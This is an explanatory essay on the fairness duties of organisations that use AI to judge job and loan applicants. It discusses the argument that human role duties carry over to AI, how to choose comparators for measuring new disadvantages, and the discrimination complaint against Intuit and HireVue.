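# Fairness duties of AI systems that judge people in place of humans

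## Social judgement and its transfer to machines

A social judgement is an assessment of someone's character, ability or intentions, or of what they deserve, that affects how others treat them. Recruiters make such judgements when they decide who seems capable, loan officers when they decide whom to believe, and caseworkers when they decide who has earned another chance. Organisations now delegate some of these judgements to artificial intelligence (AI). This raises the questions of whether whoever deploys such a system has a duty to ensure that it creates no new disadvantage for any group, and what they would have to do to fulfil that duty.

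Psychologists find that people judge each other along a few dimensions. *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, by Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, names two, warmth and competence. A person meeting a stranger has to work out at once whether the stranger means well or ill, and then whether the stranger can act on those intentions. People who seem both warm and competent almost always get a friendly reception and good treatment.

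*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) adopts Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as a "willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can check. Trust depends on how readily a person trusts others and on how trustworthy the other party appears. Much of the research divides trustworthiness into competence (skill in the relevant field), benevolence (a wish to do the truster good) and integrity (adherence to principles that fit the truster's own values). Each is a matter of degree, and their relative importance depends on the task. For example, competence may matter most when choosing an electrician, and integrity when choosing someone to look after cash.

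On these definitions, benevolence and integrity depend on who is judging. One employer may see integrity in an applicant and another may not, even if both have their facts right. When a model assesses a loan applicant, the bank, not the model, stands to lose money on a bad loan. Lerman and Dover therefore speak of "emulated" trust, meaning the trust that an observer can infer from a model's output. Social judgements are often implicit in figures labelled as something else. If a bank asks a model how much to lend an applicant, for example, the amount implies some degree of trust even though nobody requested a trust score.

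### Facts, predictions and judgements

Many automated assessments establish facts or predict events rather than make social judgements. A phone that checks whether a face is its owner's establishes a fact, and its answer is either right or wrong. A model that forecasts whether a borrower will repay predicts an event. Accuracy is harder to define for predictions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains. Suppose a tool labels ten defendants as likely to reoffend, where the label means a 70% chance. If seven of them reoffend, the label is accurate even though the other three do not reoffend, so no single case can show it to be wrong.

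Later events cannot fully settle a social judgement, such as whether a candidate has the right character for a job or whether someone with a conviction deserves a second chance. A new hire's poor performance is evidence about the employer's judgement, but somebody still has to decide what counts as poor performance. The people the employer turned away never get the chance to provide any evidence.

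One hiring decision can involve a question of fact, a social judgement and a prediction. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, describes such a case in its *Key findings* on automated recruitment. A company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate posts. It first checks role requirements such as the right to work in the UK, which is a question of fact. Everyone who passes takes an assessment that measures personality traits the company regards as desirable. This involves two social judgements, because someone chose the traits and the software rates how much of them each applicant has. The company is trying to gauge potential, which means predicting how people with little work history will turn out.

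Mistakes in the three parts are not equally easy to detect. Anyone who checks the documents can find a mistake about the right to work. A poor prediction shows up, if at all, only after the company has followed its recruits for a few years. A bad choice of desirable traits may never show up, because the company will keep hiring people who have them and find that its staff fit in well. The ICO draws a similar distinction for legal purposes. It does not regard a yes-or-no filter on the right to work as a "decision", because the filter enforces a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate.

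### From person to decision

The route from applicant to outcome usually has four steps, the first of which is the input. Applicants supply a CV, written answers, a recorded interview, or their performance in a game or psychometric test. The ICO found that employers used software to score all of these, mostly early in the process, before the candidate had dealt with a human. Some tools evaluated the language, tone and content of speech in video interviews to predict personality types, but the ICO found no employer that used biometric data to detect emotions. In public administration, the input may be a case file or a questionnaire. COMPAS, which many US states and localities use to inform decisions on bail, sentencing and parole, works from the answers to a series of questions and does not use race as an input.

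The software then turns this material into a score or a written assessment. A score can be binary (high risk or low risk) or continuous, such as a number between 0 and 1. A written assessment may resemble a colleague's note on the candidate, and a busy recruiter may read it instead of the CV.

Recruiters then need a threshold to turn scores into rejections. Suppose that 10,000 people apply and the recruiters have time to interview 500. They will set the threshold wherever it leaves 500 names, so a score of 71 out of 100 may be enough one year and too low the next. The threshold depends more on how much time the recruiters have than on who could do the job, yet it decides the outcome for most applicants.

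The last step, human sign-off, often falls short of how it is described. Employers buy these tools to save time, but they lose that time if a person seriously reviews every candidate at every stage. The ICO found that this tension was sharpest when candidates were rejected. Some employers may describe a tool as supporting a human decision when the tool is in effect making it. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which summarises the same inquiry, concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on decisions without meaningful human involvement. The evidence comes from just over 30 employers who agreed to talk to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026, so it cannot be used to estimate a national rate. However, employers who volunteer to talk to their regulator are unlikely to be the most careless.

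The second step, where the material becomes a score, now works in two different ways. In the older method, a data scientist collects past cases with known outcomes, such as employees who did well or borrowers who repaid, and an algorithm finds the features that went with those outcomes. It then looks for the same features in new people. The organisation needs records and must choose something in them to represent success. If it uses past managers' decisions about whom to hire or promote, the model learns to reproduce those decisions, including any unfairness in them. In 2018, the press reported that a recruiting algorithm at Amazon penalised women. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists this among the scandals that brought algorithmic bias to public attention.

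The newer method needs no records from the employer because a general language model has already learned from a vast amount of text. The employer only writes an instruction, such as "Act as an experienced recruiter, read this job description and this CV, rate the candidate from 1 to 10 and give reasons." A small firm can set this up in an afternoon without a data scientist. Lerman and Dover tested models in a similar way, describing a person and asking for a loan amount or a number of hours to leave children with a babysitter.

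That convenience makes it harder to know what the system is measuring. With a model trained on past cases, an investigator can at least look up which cases the builders used and what they counted as success. With an instructed language model, the standard is whatever the phrase "strong candidate" is associated with in the training text, and the employer may never have put a fuller standard into words. The two methods also mix in practice, as a firm can use a language model to summarise CVs and a model trained on past cases to rank the summaries.

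### How common these systems are

There is no official count of the people whom AI systems judge. The nearest figure for hiring comes from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, by SHRM, an American professional body for human-resources (HR) staff. In its December 2025 survey, 27% of respondents' organisations used AI in recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in HR. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100.

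The 27% figure may overstate or understate how common AI assessment is in hiring. SHRM did not weight its sample to match the economy, and the report gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. Many of the uses it found are clerical, such as scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements, so the share of organisations that use AI to assess candidates must be smaller. But the biggest employers are the most likely to use AI and also receive the most applications, so the share of applicants assessed by AI could be well above the share of employers that use it for assessment.

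Official figures cover AI in business generally, and they also show that larger firms use it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms, or 32% when weighted by employment, used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms used it most often in sales and marketing, strategy, and information technology. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more staff used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. Language models were the most common type, used by 18% of businesses, ahead of machine learning for data processing at 12%.

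Estimates also vary with who answers the survey. In surveys of senior executives, which the ONS cites for comparison, 78% of firms in the United States and 71% in the UK reported using at least one AI technology. Executives tend to report whether the firm uses AI anywhere, while lower estimates measure direct use by particular workers or departments.

Employers judge their existing staff as well as applicants. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on a survey that asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that evaluates workers by setting targets, rewarding good performance, penalising poor performance or keeping a leaderboard. About 90% of American firms had such tools, compared with an average of 35% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 11% in Japan. Much of this software is not AI, and a leaderboard of parcels delivered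 measures output more than character, so the American figure is better read as an upper limit on the share of firms that use AI to judge their staff. A study for the European Commission by the research agency Visionary Analytics, reported by Euronews (2025), gives a narrower estimate that a quarter of Europe's workplaces use algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made, including recruitment.

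The use of AI and automation in recruitment seems likely to grow. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) cites a survey by the Institute of Student Employers in which 70% of employers expected to increase their use over the next five years.

The evidence on public bodies is more a list of AI uses than a count of them. In slides that draw on OECD research, Salvi Del Pero (2026) lists uses of AI in public services, including profiling jobseekers to identify their needs, matching them to vacancies and predicting how likely they are to find work. An employment service that profiles a jobseeker as hard to place is judging that person, even if the purpose is to offer more help.

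### Terms from law and statistics

A protected group is one that discrimination law names, such as a group defined by race, sex, age or disability. Supporters of a particular football club, for example, are not a protected group.

Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in US law, means treating someone worse because they belong to a protected group. A landlord who instructs a language model to mark down disabled applicants for a flat discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in US law, means using a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. If a CV screener deducts points for every career break, more women than men will miss out on an interview, and the employer discriminates indirectly unless it can justify the rule. This can happen just as easily when the software never receives an applicant's sex.

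The base rate is the share of a group that has the trait in question. If 90 of every 100 borrowers in a group repay their loans, the group's base rate of repayment is 90%. Base rates of repayment, reoffending and success at work often differ between groups, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the questions of whether the data are accurate and what caused the difference. Base rates are harder to apply to social judgements, because a bank can count repaid loans but nobody has counted how many people in each group are honest.

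Two organisations are usually involved when an AI system judges people: the vendor, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For example, when a software company sells an interview-scoring tool to a supermarket chain, the company is the vendor and the chain is the deployer. The ICO audited developers of recruitment tools in 2024 and later held an inquiry into employers. Its overall finding in both cases was that they had more work to do to respect people's information rights.

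## The argument that human duties carry over to the machine's role

The people who used to decide on loans and jobs had duties to those they judged. One argument for fairness in AI systems is that these duties carry over when a machine takes on the work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter.

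They imagine a bank that uses a machine-learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because it hides applicants' race from the algorithm, which was part of its reason for adopting the system. Yet its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. When tested on ten real applicants whom a separate panel of human judges rated equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

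It is easier to find out what went wrong with some kinds of algorithm than with others. It may be nearly impossible to discover why, or even how, a complicated neural network is sorting people by race. A decision tree takes each applicant through a readable series of questions, so an auditor might find that it uses the addresses of people who were born or used to live in mostly poor areas. Hiding race from the algorithm then achieves little, because address can stand in for it.

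Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that when an algorithm takes over thinking that has a social dimension and that humans used to do, "the AI algorithm inherits the social requirements". They do not think that every machine raises new moral questions. Designing a robot arm that avoids crushing bystanders involves new programming, but they consider it morally much like designing a flame-retardant sofa.

They name six of these requirements: responsibility, transparency, auditability, incorruptibility, predictability and "a tendency to not make innocent victims scream with helpless frustration". Their example of such frustration is a person whose loan application seems excellent but is rejected by every bank in the world, for reasons nobody can find out even in principle. To explain predictability, they compare AI systems with courts, which follow precedent so that people can plan their lives and write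 contracts knowing how judges will read them. Incorruptibility matters for software that screens luggage for bombs, for example, because smugglers will look for a shape that hides a pistol from it. On responsibility, they point out that officials already hide behind procedures that spread blame so widely that nobody is held responsible. An AI system could protect officials from blame even better. An official who can override it, and who will be blamed if the override goes wrong, has a career reason to leave its decision alone.

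Fairness between groups is the central issue in the mortgage case, but it is missing from the list. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call the list far from exhaustive, so they don't deny that fairness belongs on it. The omission still matters, because a bank could meet nearly all their criteria and still discriminate. It could publish its rule about old addresses, apply the rule predictably, open its records to auditors and name a director who answers for the results, while turning away the same black applicants. Fairness therefore needs its own place on the list. It meets their test for inclusion, which is that a criterion applies to humans who do the same work. A loan officer who approved only the white applicants among ten equally qualified ones would be discriminating.

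### The argument in steps

Bostrom and Yudkowsky compress their reasoning into the word "inherits". Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People in certain roles, such as loan officers and recruiters, owe duties to those they judge, including a duty to treat groups fairly.
2. These duties belong to the role, whoever or whatever fills it.
3. An AI system now fills the role.
4. Therefore, somebody must make sure that the duties are still fulfilled when the AI system does the judging.

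Most people would agree that a loan officer owes applicants something. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant argue that decision-makers have "duties of consideration" towards the people they decide about. These duties cover what decision-makers make the effort to learn and how they act on it. In their view, organisations that use automated systems sometimes violate these duties, and this is a strong objection to systems whose workings nobody can see.

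Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from the political philosophy of John Rawls. Rawls held that principles of justice apply to institutions with a profound and pervasive effect on people's life chances. Gabriel argues that AI systems now have such an effect when they help determine who gets a loan, a welfare payment or parole. This reasoning applies whether or not a human used to do the job, so it also covers systems such as a search engine that determines which job advertisements people see.

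People's duties vary greatly by role. A judge owes a defendant a hearing and reasons. Someone choosing guests for a dinner party also judges people, but owes the uninvited no explanation, so software that drew up the guest list would inherit almost no duties. Lenders and employers fall in between. An employer need not hire any particular applicant, but must not reject people because of their race.

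People also disagree about what human lenders must do to be fair. On a formal view, a lender treats applicants fairly if it applies the same criteria to everyone and ignores characteristics such as race. Gabriel thinks Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity goes further and requires that people of similar ability have roughly equal prospects whatever their race, sex or class. The argument from roles can show that a bank keeps its duties when it switches to software, but it cannot settle this disagreement about how demanding those duties are.

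The best reason to think that the duties belong to the role is that they remain when one human replaces another. If a loan officer retires, applicants keep their claim to fair treatment, and they would keep it if the bank sent its applications to an outside firm. If software were an exception, any organisation could escape its duties by buying software. The bank in the mortgage case comes close to attempting this when it treats the fact that the algorithm is not given applicants' race as settling the matter.

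### Whether fairness needs a human judge

When a loan officer retires, however, another person takes over, and there may be some duties that only a person can fulfil. People who hold this view often defend a "right to a human decision". The University of Oxford's notice for a lecture by the philosopher Linda Eggert, *Ethics, AI, and the "right to a human decision"*, defines this roughly as a right not to be subject to fully automated decision-making.

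Eggert (2023), in *Autonomised harming*, discusses self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. She argues that artificial agents lack rights and duties, which our moral rules about harming people rely on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies her work to algorithms that judge people. Machines lack what Eggert calls "moral receptiveness", the ability to appreciate the moral dimension of their actions. A recruiter who learns that a candidate's career break began when her child fell ill might see that it would be wrong to hold the break against her. A language model might disregard the break too, but on Eggert's view it would do so without appreciating anything about her situation.

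A fair decision may not always require such appreciation. Schools sometimes allocate places by lottery, which involves none, and many parents accept this as fair. Unlike losing a lottery, however, a low score for trustworthiness is a verdict on the person. The case for a human judge is therefore stronger for social judgements than for allocating scarce places.

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, develops this thought for judges and doctors. The philosopher Stephen Darwall called the respect due to anyone simply as a human moral agent "recognition respect". Susienka argues that when a decision will change someone's life, this respect requires a person to "bear the moral weight" of it, which means endorsing the decision for this particular individual while understanding what it will do to their life. A judge who merely reads out a sentence chosen by software does not do this. The defendant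 is wronged even if human experts agree that the sentence is correct, and even if the same software sentences everybody without bias.

Susienka also objects that software judges a defendant statistically, by postcode, the parents' record and what usually happens to similar people, when the defendant deserves a judgement about his or her own case. The objection is less persuasive as a contrast with humans, who also judge individuals by generalising about groups, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. And a recruiter who skims 400 CVs in a day takes little moral responsibility for each judgement. The objection is most convincing where the machine would replace a human who really does pay attention to the person being judged.

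*Bearing the Moral Weight* is further limited to cases that affect people's fundamental interests, especially life and liberty. These clearly include sentencing and parole but not decisions about a part-time supermarket job. Decisions about benefits that a family needs for food are harder to classify. Susienka would leave the boundary to public deliberation.

Handing judgment to machines may also harm the people who stop judging. Susienka argues that people who apply a law to real defendants keep asking whether the law is right, and that they lose this habit when they hand over the work. Van Grunsven (2026) makes the related claim that modern law aspires to help people become better at perceiving what matters morally, and that AI in legal practice is likely to erode this aspiration. The same could happen in hiring. A manager who has to turn down a good candidate because of a rule about career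 breaks may begin to doubt the rule. Software can apply that rule to 10,000 people without anyone meeting those it excludes.

The legal scholar Danielle Citron's argument concerns procedure more than moral insight. According to the encyclopedia's summary, her view is that some decisions require a process in which people can challenge the result and be heard, and that automation may remove that opportunity. Citron and Ryan Calo add that legislatures hand certain decisions to public agencies because of their expertise, so an agency that passes those decisions on to software may undermine the justification for having such agencies. One reply in the encyclopedia is that a more accurate algorithm might itself supply the expertise. That reply addresses the point about expertise, but it doesn't address people's loss of the chance to be heard.

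Not every official decision needs a hearing before a person at the outset. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver filmed running a red light, for whom a brief description of the incident is enough explanation. An online application for a sport fishing licence is also simple, because the stakes are low. Automating such decisions can be legitimate as long as people can appeal to a human without travelling far or waiting long. Neither example involves much social judgement, though. Nobody has to assess the driver's character, for instance, because the camera establishes where the car was.

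None of these objections releases an organisation from its duties when it automates. If a defendant has a right to a human judge, a court that leaves sentencing to software violates that right, however even-handed the software. The objections do show that premise 2 is too simple, because some duties still apply when software does the judging, while others are reasons to keep a human judge. A bank can use software and still fulfil its duty not to mark people down for their race, but it cannot use software to fulfil a duty to have a person listen to the applicant, if it has one.

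### Whether an algorithm can be unfair

*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation. According to the slide, "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. If a computer cannot answer for its decisions, it is odd to think of it as having duties, and premise 3 looks doubtful. On this view, the role of loan officer includes being someone applicants can blame.

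Korecki, Köstner and colleagues (2024), in *The man behind the curtain*, give this objection a philosophical basis by distinguishing between being unfair in the proper sense and being unfair by analogy. Aristotle observed that people call food healthy because it contributes to health, although strictly only the eater can be healthy. Similarly, people call an economic system unfair because it plays a part in unfair treatment, without blaming the system itself. To be unfair in the proper sense, an agent must be able to set its own goals, be conscious of itself, act freely, give reasons and bear responsibility. They argue that present AI fails this test because it pursues an objective that someone else has chosen, so an algorithm can be unfair only by analogy.

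One could question that argument now that AI agents plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Susienka accepts that many AI systems are agents in the limited sense that they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but denies that they can take moral responsibility. She adds that even if they could, they would not have the relationships that give people obligations to one another.

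The duty falls on the people and organisations that build and use the system, whether or not the system is an agent. A bank already has to answer for its human loan officers, who are agents, so it would still have to answer for its software if the software were an agent too. If the software is only a tool, the bank is responsible for how it uses it. Gabriel accordingly holds that those who develop and deploy AI have a duty to test systems before use and to explain their performance in terms that non-specialists can follow. The IBM slide gives a good reason for insisting that some human is accountable, but not for barring computers from making the decision.

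"Inherits" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because it suggests that the duty to treat mortgage applicants fairly passes to a new owner, when it never leaves the bank. Premise 3 should be that the bank now uses an AI system to do work that its staff used to do, and the conclusion should be that the bank must still fulfil its duties. This version doesn't depend on whether machines can be unfair. It also rules out the excuse "I only did what the AI told me", which Korecki and colleagues expect to become common.

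The revised argument also fits how these systems work in practice. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that fairness belongs to the whole decision-making system, including the institution, its staff and the people it judges, and that asking whether the algorithm alone is fair is "effectively a category error". His evidence includes a study of Kentucky courts, where the introduction of risk scores helped white defendants more than black ones. The scores were not more racially biased than the judges' own discretion, and within the same county both groups saw similar increases in release. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, which an inspection of the software alone would not have revealed.

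### The same standard as for humans, or a different one

If human duties simply carry over to the machine, a bank's software should meet the same standard of fairness that its loan officers had to meet. Some writers think software can be fairer than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Cass Sunstein and Orly Lobel as arguing that algorithmic decisions promote fairness by reducing bias.

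Suppose that an employer's recruiters wrongly reject 30 of every 100 qualified women and 20 of every 100 qualified men, while software would wrongly reject 22 of the women and the same number of men as the recruiters. The software still treats women worse, but replacing the recruiters with it would prevent eight wrongful rejections for every 100 qualified women. If the employer refused, on grounds of fairness, to use any software until the gap was zero, it would keep the more biased recruiters.

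Sunstein and Lobel's point is a good reason to adopt the better judge, but it leaves open what the employer owes afterwards. An official who takes fewer bribes than the previous one is an improvement but still has to stop taking them. Likewise, the employer still has to justify or remedy the remaining gap of two women in every hundred.

Gabriel sees no reason to think that bias matters less when an automated system inherits it from the officials who used to do a similar job. He suggests that one might even regard the system's errors as worse, since it has the potential to do better than humans. This argument has some force, because people find it hard to rid themselves of a prejudice, whereas a developer who discovers one in software can often do something about it and is at fault for not trying. The scale at which these systems are used is another reason to expect more of them. A fault in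 a popular hiring product affects applicants to every employer that uses it, while a prejudiced recruiter affects only the applicants he or she reviews.

The best-known dispute over double standards concerns explanation. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that human decision-making is opaque too, and that some demands for explainable AI are stricter than they need to be. When managers explain why they promoted someone, they give everyday reasons, such as reliability or experience, and nobody asks them to describe their brain activity. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. The encyclopedia lists this dispute as open. It also cites Michael Selmi's remark that the human mind can be the ultimate "black box", and Gabbrielle Johnson's argument that humans and machines are both bound to be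 biased because both generalise from past cases.

Who is right depends partly on what explanations are for. One purpose is to help people detect and correct mistakes. An algorithm's opacity makes this harder, but investigators can run the same software on thousands of slightly altered applications, whereas a recruiter would get tired or suspicious. This supports demanding more testing of software than of people, but not necessarily more explanation. Another purpose is to show respect to the person who has lost out. A rejected applicant seems to deserve this equally whether a person or a program did the scoring, which favours a single standard. Human explanations can also be unreliable, because a recruiter may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with the decision.

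If humans and AI systems should meet the same standard of fairness, the standard for humans could also change. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) discusses whether views about fair algorithms should change views about fairness elsewhere. Critics of the COMPAS reoffending tool called it unfair because it wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Employers rarely calculate such error rates for individual recruiters. Anyone who thinks unequal error rates make software unfair has to explain why the same disparity would not make a recruiter unfair.

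Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, regards the question of whether humans or machines are fairer as a "red herring". Xiang argues that AI reflects patterns in society and the outlook of the people who make it, so the question is like asking whether a woman or her reflection is more beautiful. For Xiang, the useful questions are what people can learn from the reflection and how to make AI fairer. This is a sound warning against praising a system for matching the prejudices in its training data. But an employer choosing whether recruiters or software will read applications still needs the comparison, because the two can differ a good deal in whom they reject.

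### Duties owed to everyone

The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished what people are due in relation to others from what they are due regardless of how others fare. Narayanan objects that debate about algorithms has concentrated on comparisons between groups and neglected what institutions owe each person they judge. He asks the reader to imagine that journalists had examined COMPAS and found no racial disparity. Serious questions would remain about whether a state may lock people up for crimes they have not yet committed, and whether defendants could understand and challenge their scores.

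Narayanan finds an even clearer case in hiring. Some tools infer personality from a recorded video interview, or from a game that measures how long a candidate waits before popping a virtual balloon. He knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors check whether such tools predict job performance, although vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits. When reporters at Bavarian Broadcasting tested one video tool in 2021, it scored the same video much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face.

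A tool that scored everyone at random would, over enough applicants, treat all groups alike. Narayanan thinks it would still harm candidates by demeaning them, because their prospects would depend on performing for a machine and guessing what earns a high score. He also notes that employers use such screening mostly for lower-paid work, such as jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build it. The usual measures of fairness miss this inequality because each compares only people judged by the same system.

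An employer might reply that its old interviews were not much better. Narayanan partly agrees, and suspects that employers tolerate unproven tools partly because traditional interviews are not very effective either. If so, the software may pick staff about as well as the interviewers did, and an argument that requires it only to match the previous judges gives little reason to object. On a more demanding version of the argument, candidates were always owed a relevant assessment, many employers were already failing to provide one, and buying software does not excuse that failure.

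Narayanan regards unequal error rates between groups as a meaningful warning sign that a decision-making system may be discriminating, and he credits campaigners for fair algorithms with forcing companies and governments to fix some real cases. But he objects to treating equality between groups as all that fairness requires. The inheritance argument can easily accommodate this objection, because it makes the duty to avoid disadvantaging any group one requirement among several. Most of the items on Bostrom and Yudkowsky's list, including transparency and predictability, are things a bank owes every applicant.

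## What counts as a new disadvantage

An employer can only tell whether its software has made a group worse off by comparing the software with an alternative, called the comparator. A disadvantage is new if the group would not have suffered it, or would have suffered it less, under the chosen comparator. The obvious comparator is the people who used to do the judging. Software that replaces them can affect an existing disadvantage in several ways, or introduce one that human judges did not cause.

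Software may copy an existing disadvantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who wants reliable staff and judges applicants by references from their previous employers. If those employers were quicker to call a woman unreliable than a man who missed just as much work, software that learns from the references will rate women lower too.

Software may also enlarge an existing disadvantage. Suppose managers choosing between a man and a woman with otherwise equal records picked the man 55 times out of 100. Software that always predicts the managers' more likely choice will pick the man all 100 times.

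Sometimes a disadvantage moves to a different group. An employer that replaces interviews with a timed computer game may protect applicants with foreign accents from prejudiced interviewers. But applicants with a hand tremor who would have interviewed well may fail the game.

The disadvantage may also be one that did not exist before. The encyclopedia describes a study by Lambrecht and Tucker of an advertisement for careers in science and engineering. The advertisement reached more men than women, although the advertiser had set it up to be gender-neutral. Lambrecht and Tucker hypothesize that other advertisers valued women's attention more and outbid this one. If so, women missed the advertisement without anyone doubting their ability as engineers.

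### Three comparators

The recruiters whom the software replaced are often the easiest comparator to use, because the employer may have records of their decisions. But using them as the comparator treats any prejudice they had as normal. The comparison also goes out of date, because ten years later nobody will know how those recruiters would have judged the current applicants.

A second possible comparator is the best available alternative, which might be a rival product, the same product with different settings, or software for most applicants and a person for the rest. Lazar and Stone, whom the encyclopedia cites, use this kind of standard. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably compromising its predictions for advantaged groups. It is difficult to decide how thoroughly an employer has to look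 for alternatives and how much it has to spend on them.

The most demanding comparison is with a just procedure, one that gives all applicants the assessment they are owed. To make this comparison, an employer needs to know who could do the job, and people also disagree about what justice requires.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Under human judges, 40% of group A and 30% of group B pass a screening interview. Under a machine, 42% of A and 38% of B pass. But one in twenty members of B has a speech impairment, and the pass rate for these members falls from 25% to 5%. Suppose a rival product would pass 42% of A, 41% of B and 30% of B's speech-impaired members. Suppose, finally, that everyone is equally likely to be able to do the job, so a just procedure would pass 42% of each group. The table shows the machine's effect in percentage points.

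| Comparator | Group A | Group B | Speech-impaired members of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human judges | +2 | +8 | −20 |
| The rival product | 0 | −3 | −25 |
| A just procedure | 0 | −4 | −37 |

Group B as a whole does better under the machine than under the human judges, but worse than under either of the other comparators. The employer and a critic could therefore truthfully make opposite claims about whether the machine helped or disadvantaged the group. Speech-impaired applicants do worse on every comparison, but an employer that looked only at the average for B would miss this.

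Each comparator serves a different purpose. An employer deciding whether to automate needs to compare the system with its own recruiters, and one choosing a product needs to compare it with the others on sale. Comparing the system with a just procedure shows what would still be unfair after the employer had made both choices well.

### Whether any group may lose

People who agree on the comparator can still disagree about what the duty forbids. On a strict reading, it forbids making any group worse off. The machine then fails because it disadvantages speech-impaired applicants, however much everyone else gains. This reading prevents an employer from improving outcomes for some people by worsening them for others, but it has two problems.

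Whether a change breaks a strict rule against new disadvantages depends on how finely the employer divides people into groups. If the employer compares only groups A and B, neither loses. If it divides people finely enough, almost any change will hurt some group, such as left-handed applicants from one town. A strict rule therefore needs a list of the groups that count.

The other problem arises when places are limited. Suppose 2,000 people apply from each group, and the human judges pass 1,400 of the 4,000 while the machine passes 1,600. If the employer has only 1,400 places and scales the machine's results down in proportion, it takes 735 people from A and 665 from B. The pass rate for A falls from 40% to about 37%, so the strict reading forbids the change, even if A's old lead came entirely from the judges' prejudice. One possible solution is to compare the machine's results with those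 of the just procedure instead. With 1,400 places and equally able groups, the just procedure would pass 35% of each, so A would still have more than its fair share.

On an aggregate reading, only the total effect matters. Without a limit on places, the machine passes 40 more people from A and 180 more from the rest of B, but 20 fewer speech-impaired people. The net gain is 200, and the gap between A and B narrows from ten points to four. The objection is that the losses fall on the people who were already doing worst. Each speech-impaired applicant's chance of passing falls by 20 points, while nobody else's rises by more than about 9.5. On an aggregate reading, the machine would be acceptable even if it rejected every speech-impaired applicant.

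A third reading gives priority to the worst-off. In a moderate version, gains and losses count for more when the people affected are badly off. With 220 gains and 20 losses, the machine is better unless each loss counts for more than eleven times as much as a gain. In an absolute version, only the worst-off group counts, and the machine is unacceptable because that group's pass rate falls from 25% to 5%.

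These disagreements matter less if the fault is easy to fix. If the employer let speech-impaired applicants type their answers and their pass rate returned to 25%, 20 more people would pass and nobody would be worse off. The machine without typing would then be worse than the machine with it on all three readings. The hard cases are those where a fix would be expensive or would make the system worse for others.

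### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

A real dispute involves a similar disadvantage, though the parties disagree about what happened. On 19 March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other legal organisations filed a complaint against Intuit, which makes tax software, and HireVue, which supplies video interviews. Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025) says the complaint went to the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The organisations represent D.K., a Pawnee woman who is Deaf, uses American Sign Language and speaks English with a deaf accent.

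The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* gives D.K.'s side. She did seasonal work for Intuit from late 2019 and earned a bonus every year. By 2021 she was a lead on a team of about 400 tax associates. As an associate, she had received one surprisingly low score from software that measured how closely she followed telephone scripts. She and her manager realised that the software was not recognising her accent correctly. Customers had praised her on the phone, but Intuit moved her to written chat instead of fixing the software. In 2023 she warned the chair of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants.

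In spring 2024 D.K.'s manager encouraged her to apply for promotion to seasonal manager. Intuit asked her to complete a HireVue interview, in which a recorded speaker asks questions and the applicant records answers. She asked for a human captioner. Intuit told her she could turn on HireVue's subtitles, but she found no such option and had to rely on her browser's less accurate automatic captions. Intuit rejected her in August. In September she received an email advising her to give more concise and direct answers and to "practice active listening". In an account for the ACLU of Oklahoma, D.K. called the comment "deeply offensive".

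Her lawyers allege that HireVue's system transcribes speech, interprets the transcript with a second AI system and then scores the answers, so a transcription error can affect both later steps. They cite a study in which several speech-recognition systems performed ten times worse for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, getting half their words wrong on average. They also allege that such systems work worse for speakers of Indigenous dialects of English. They argue that the companies broke Colorado's anti-discrimination law, the Americans with Disabilities Act and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race.

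Both companies told HR Dive, a trade publication, that the complaint was entirely without merit. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said the complaint rested on a mistaken assumption because Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

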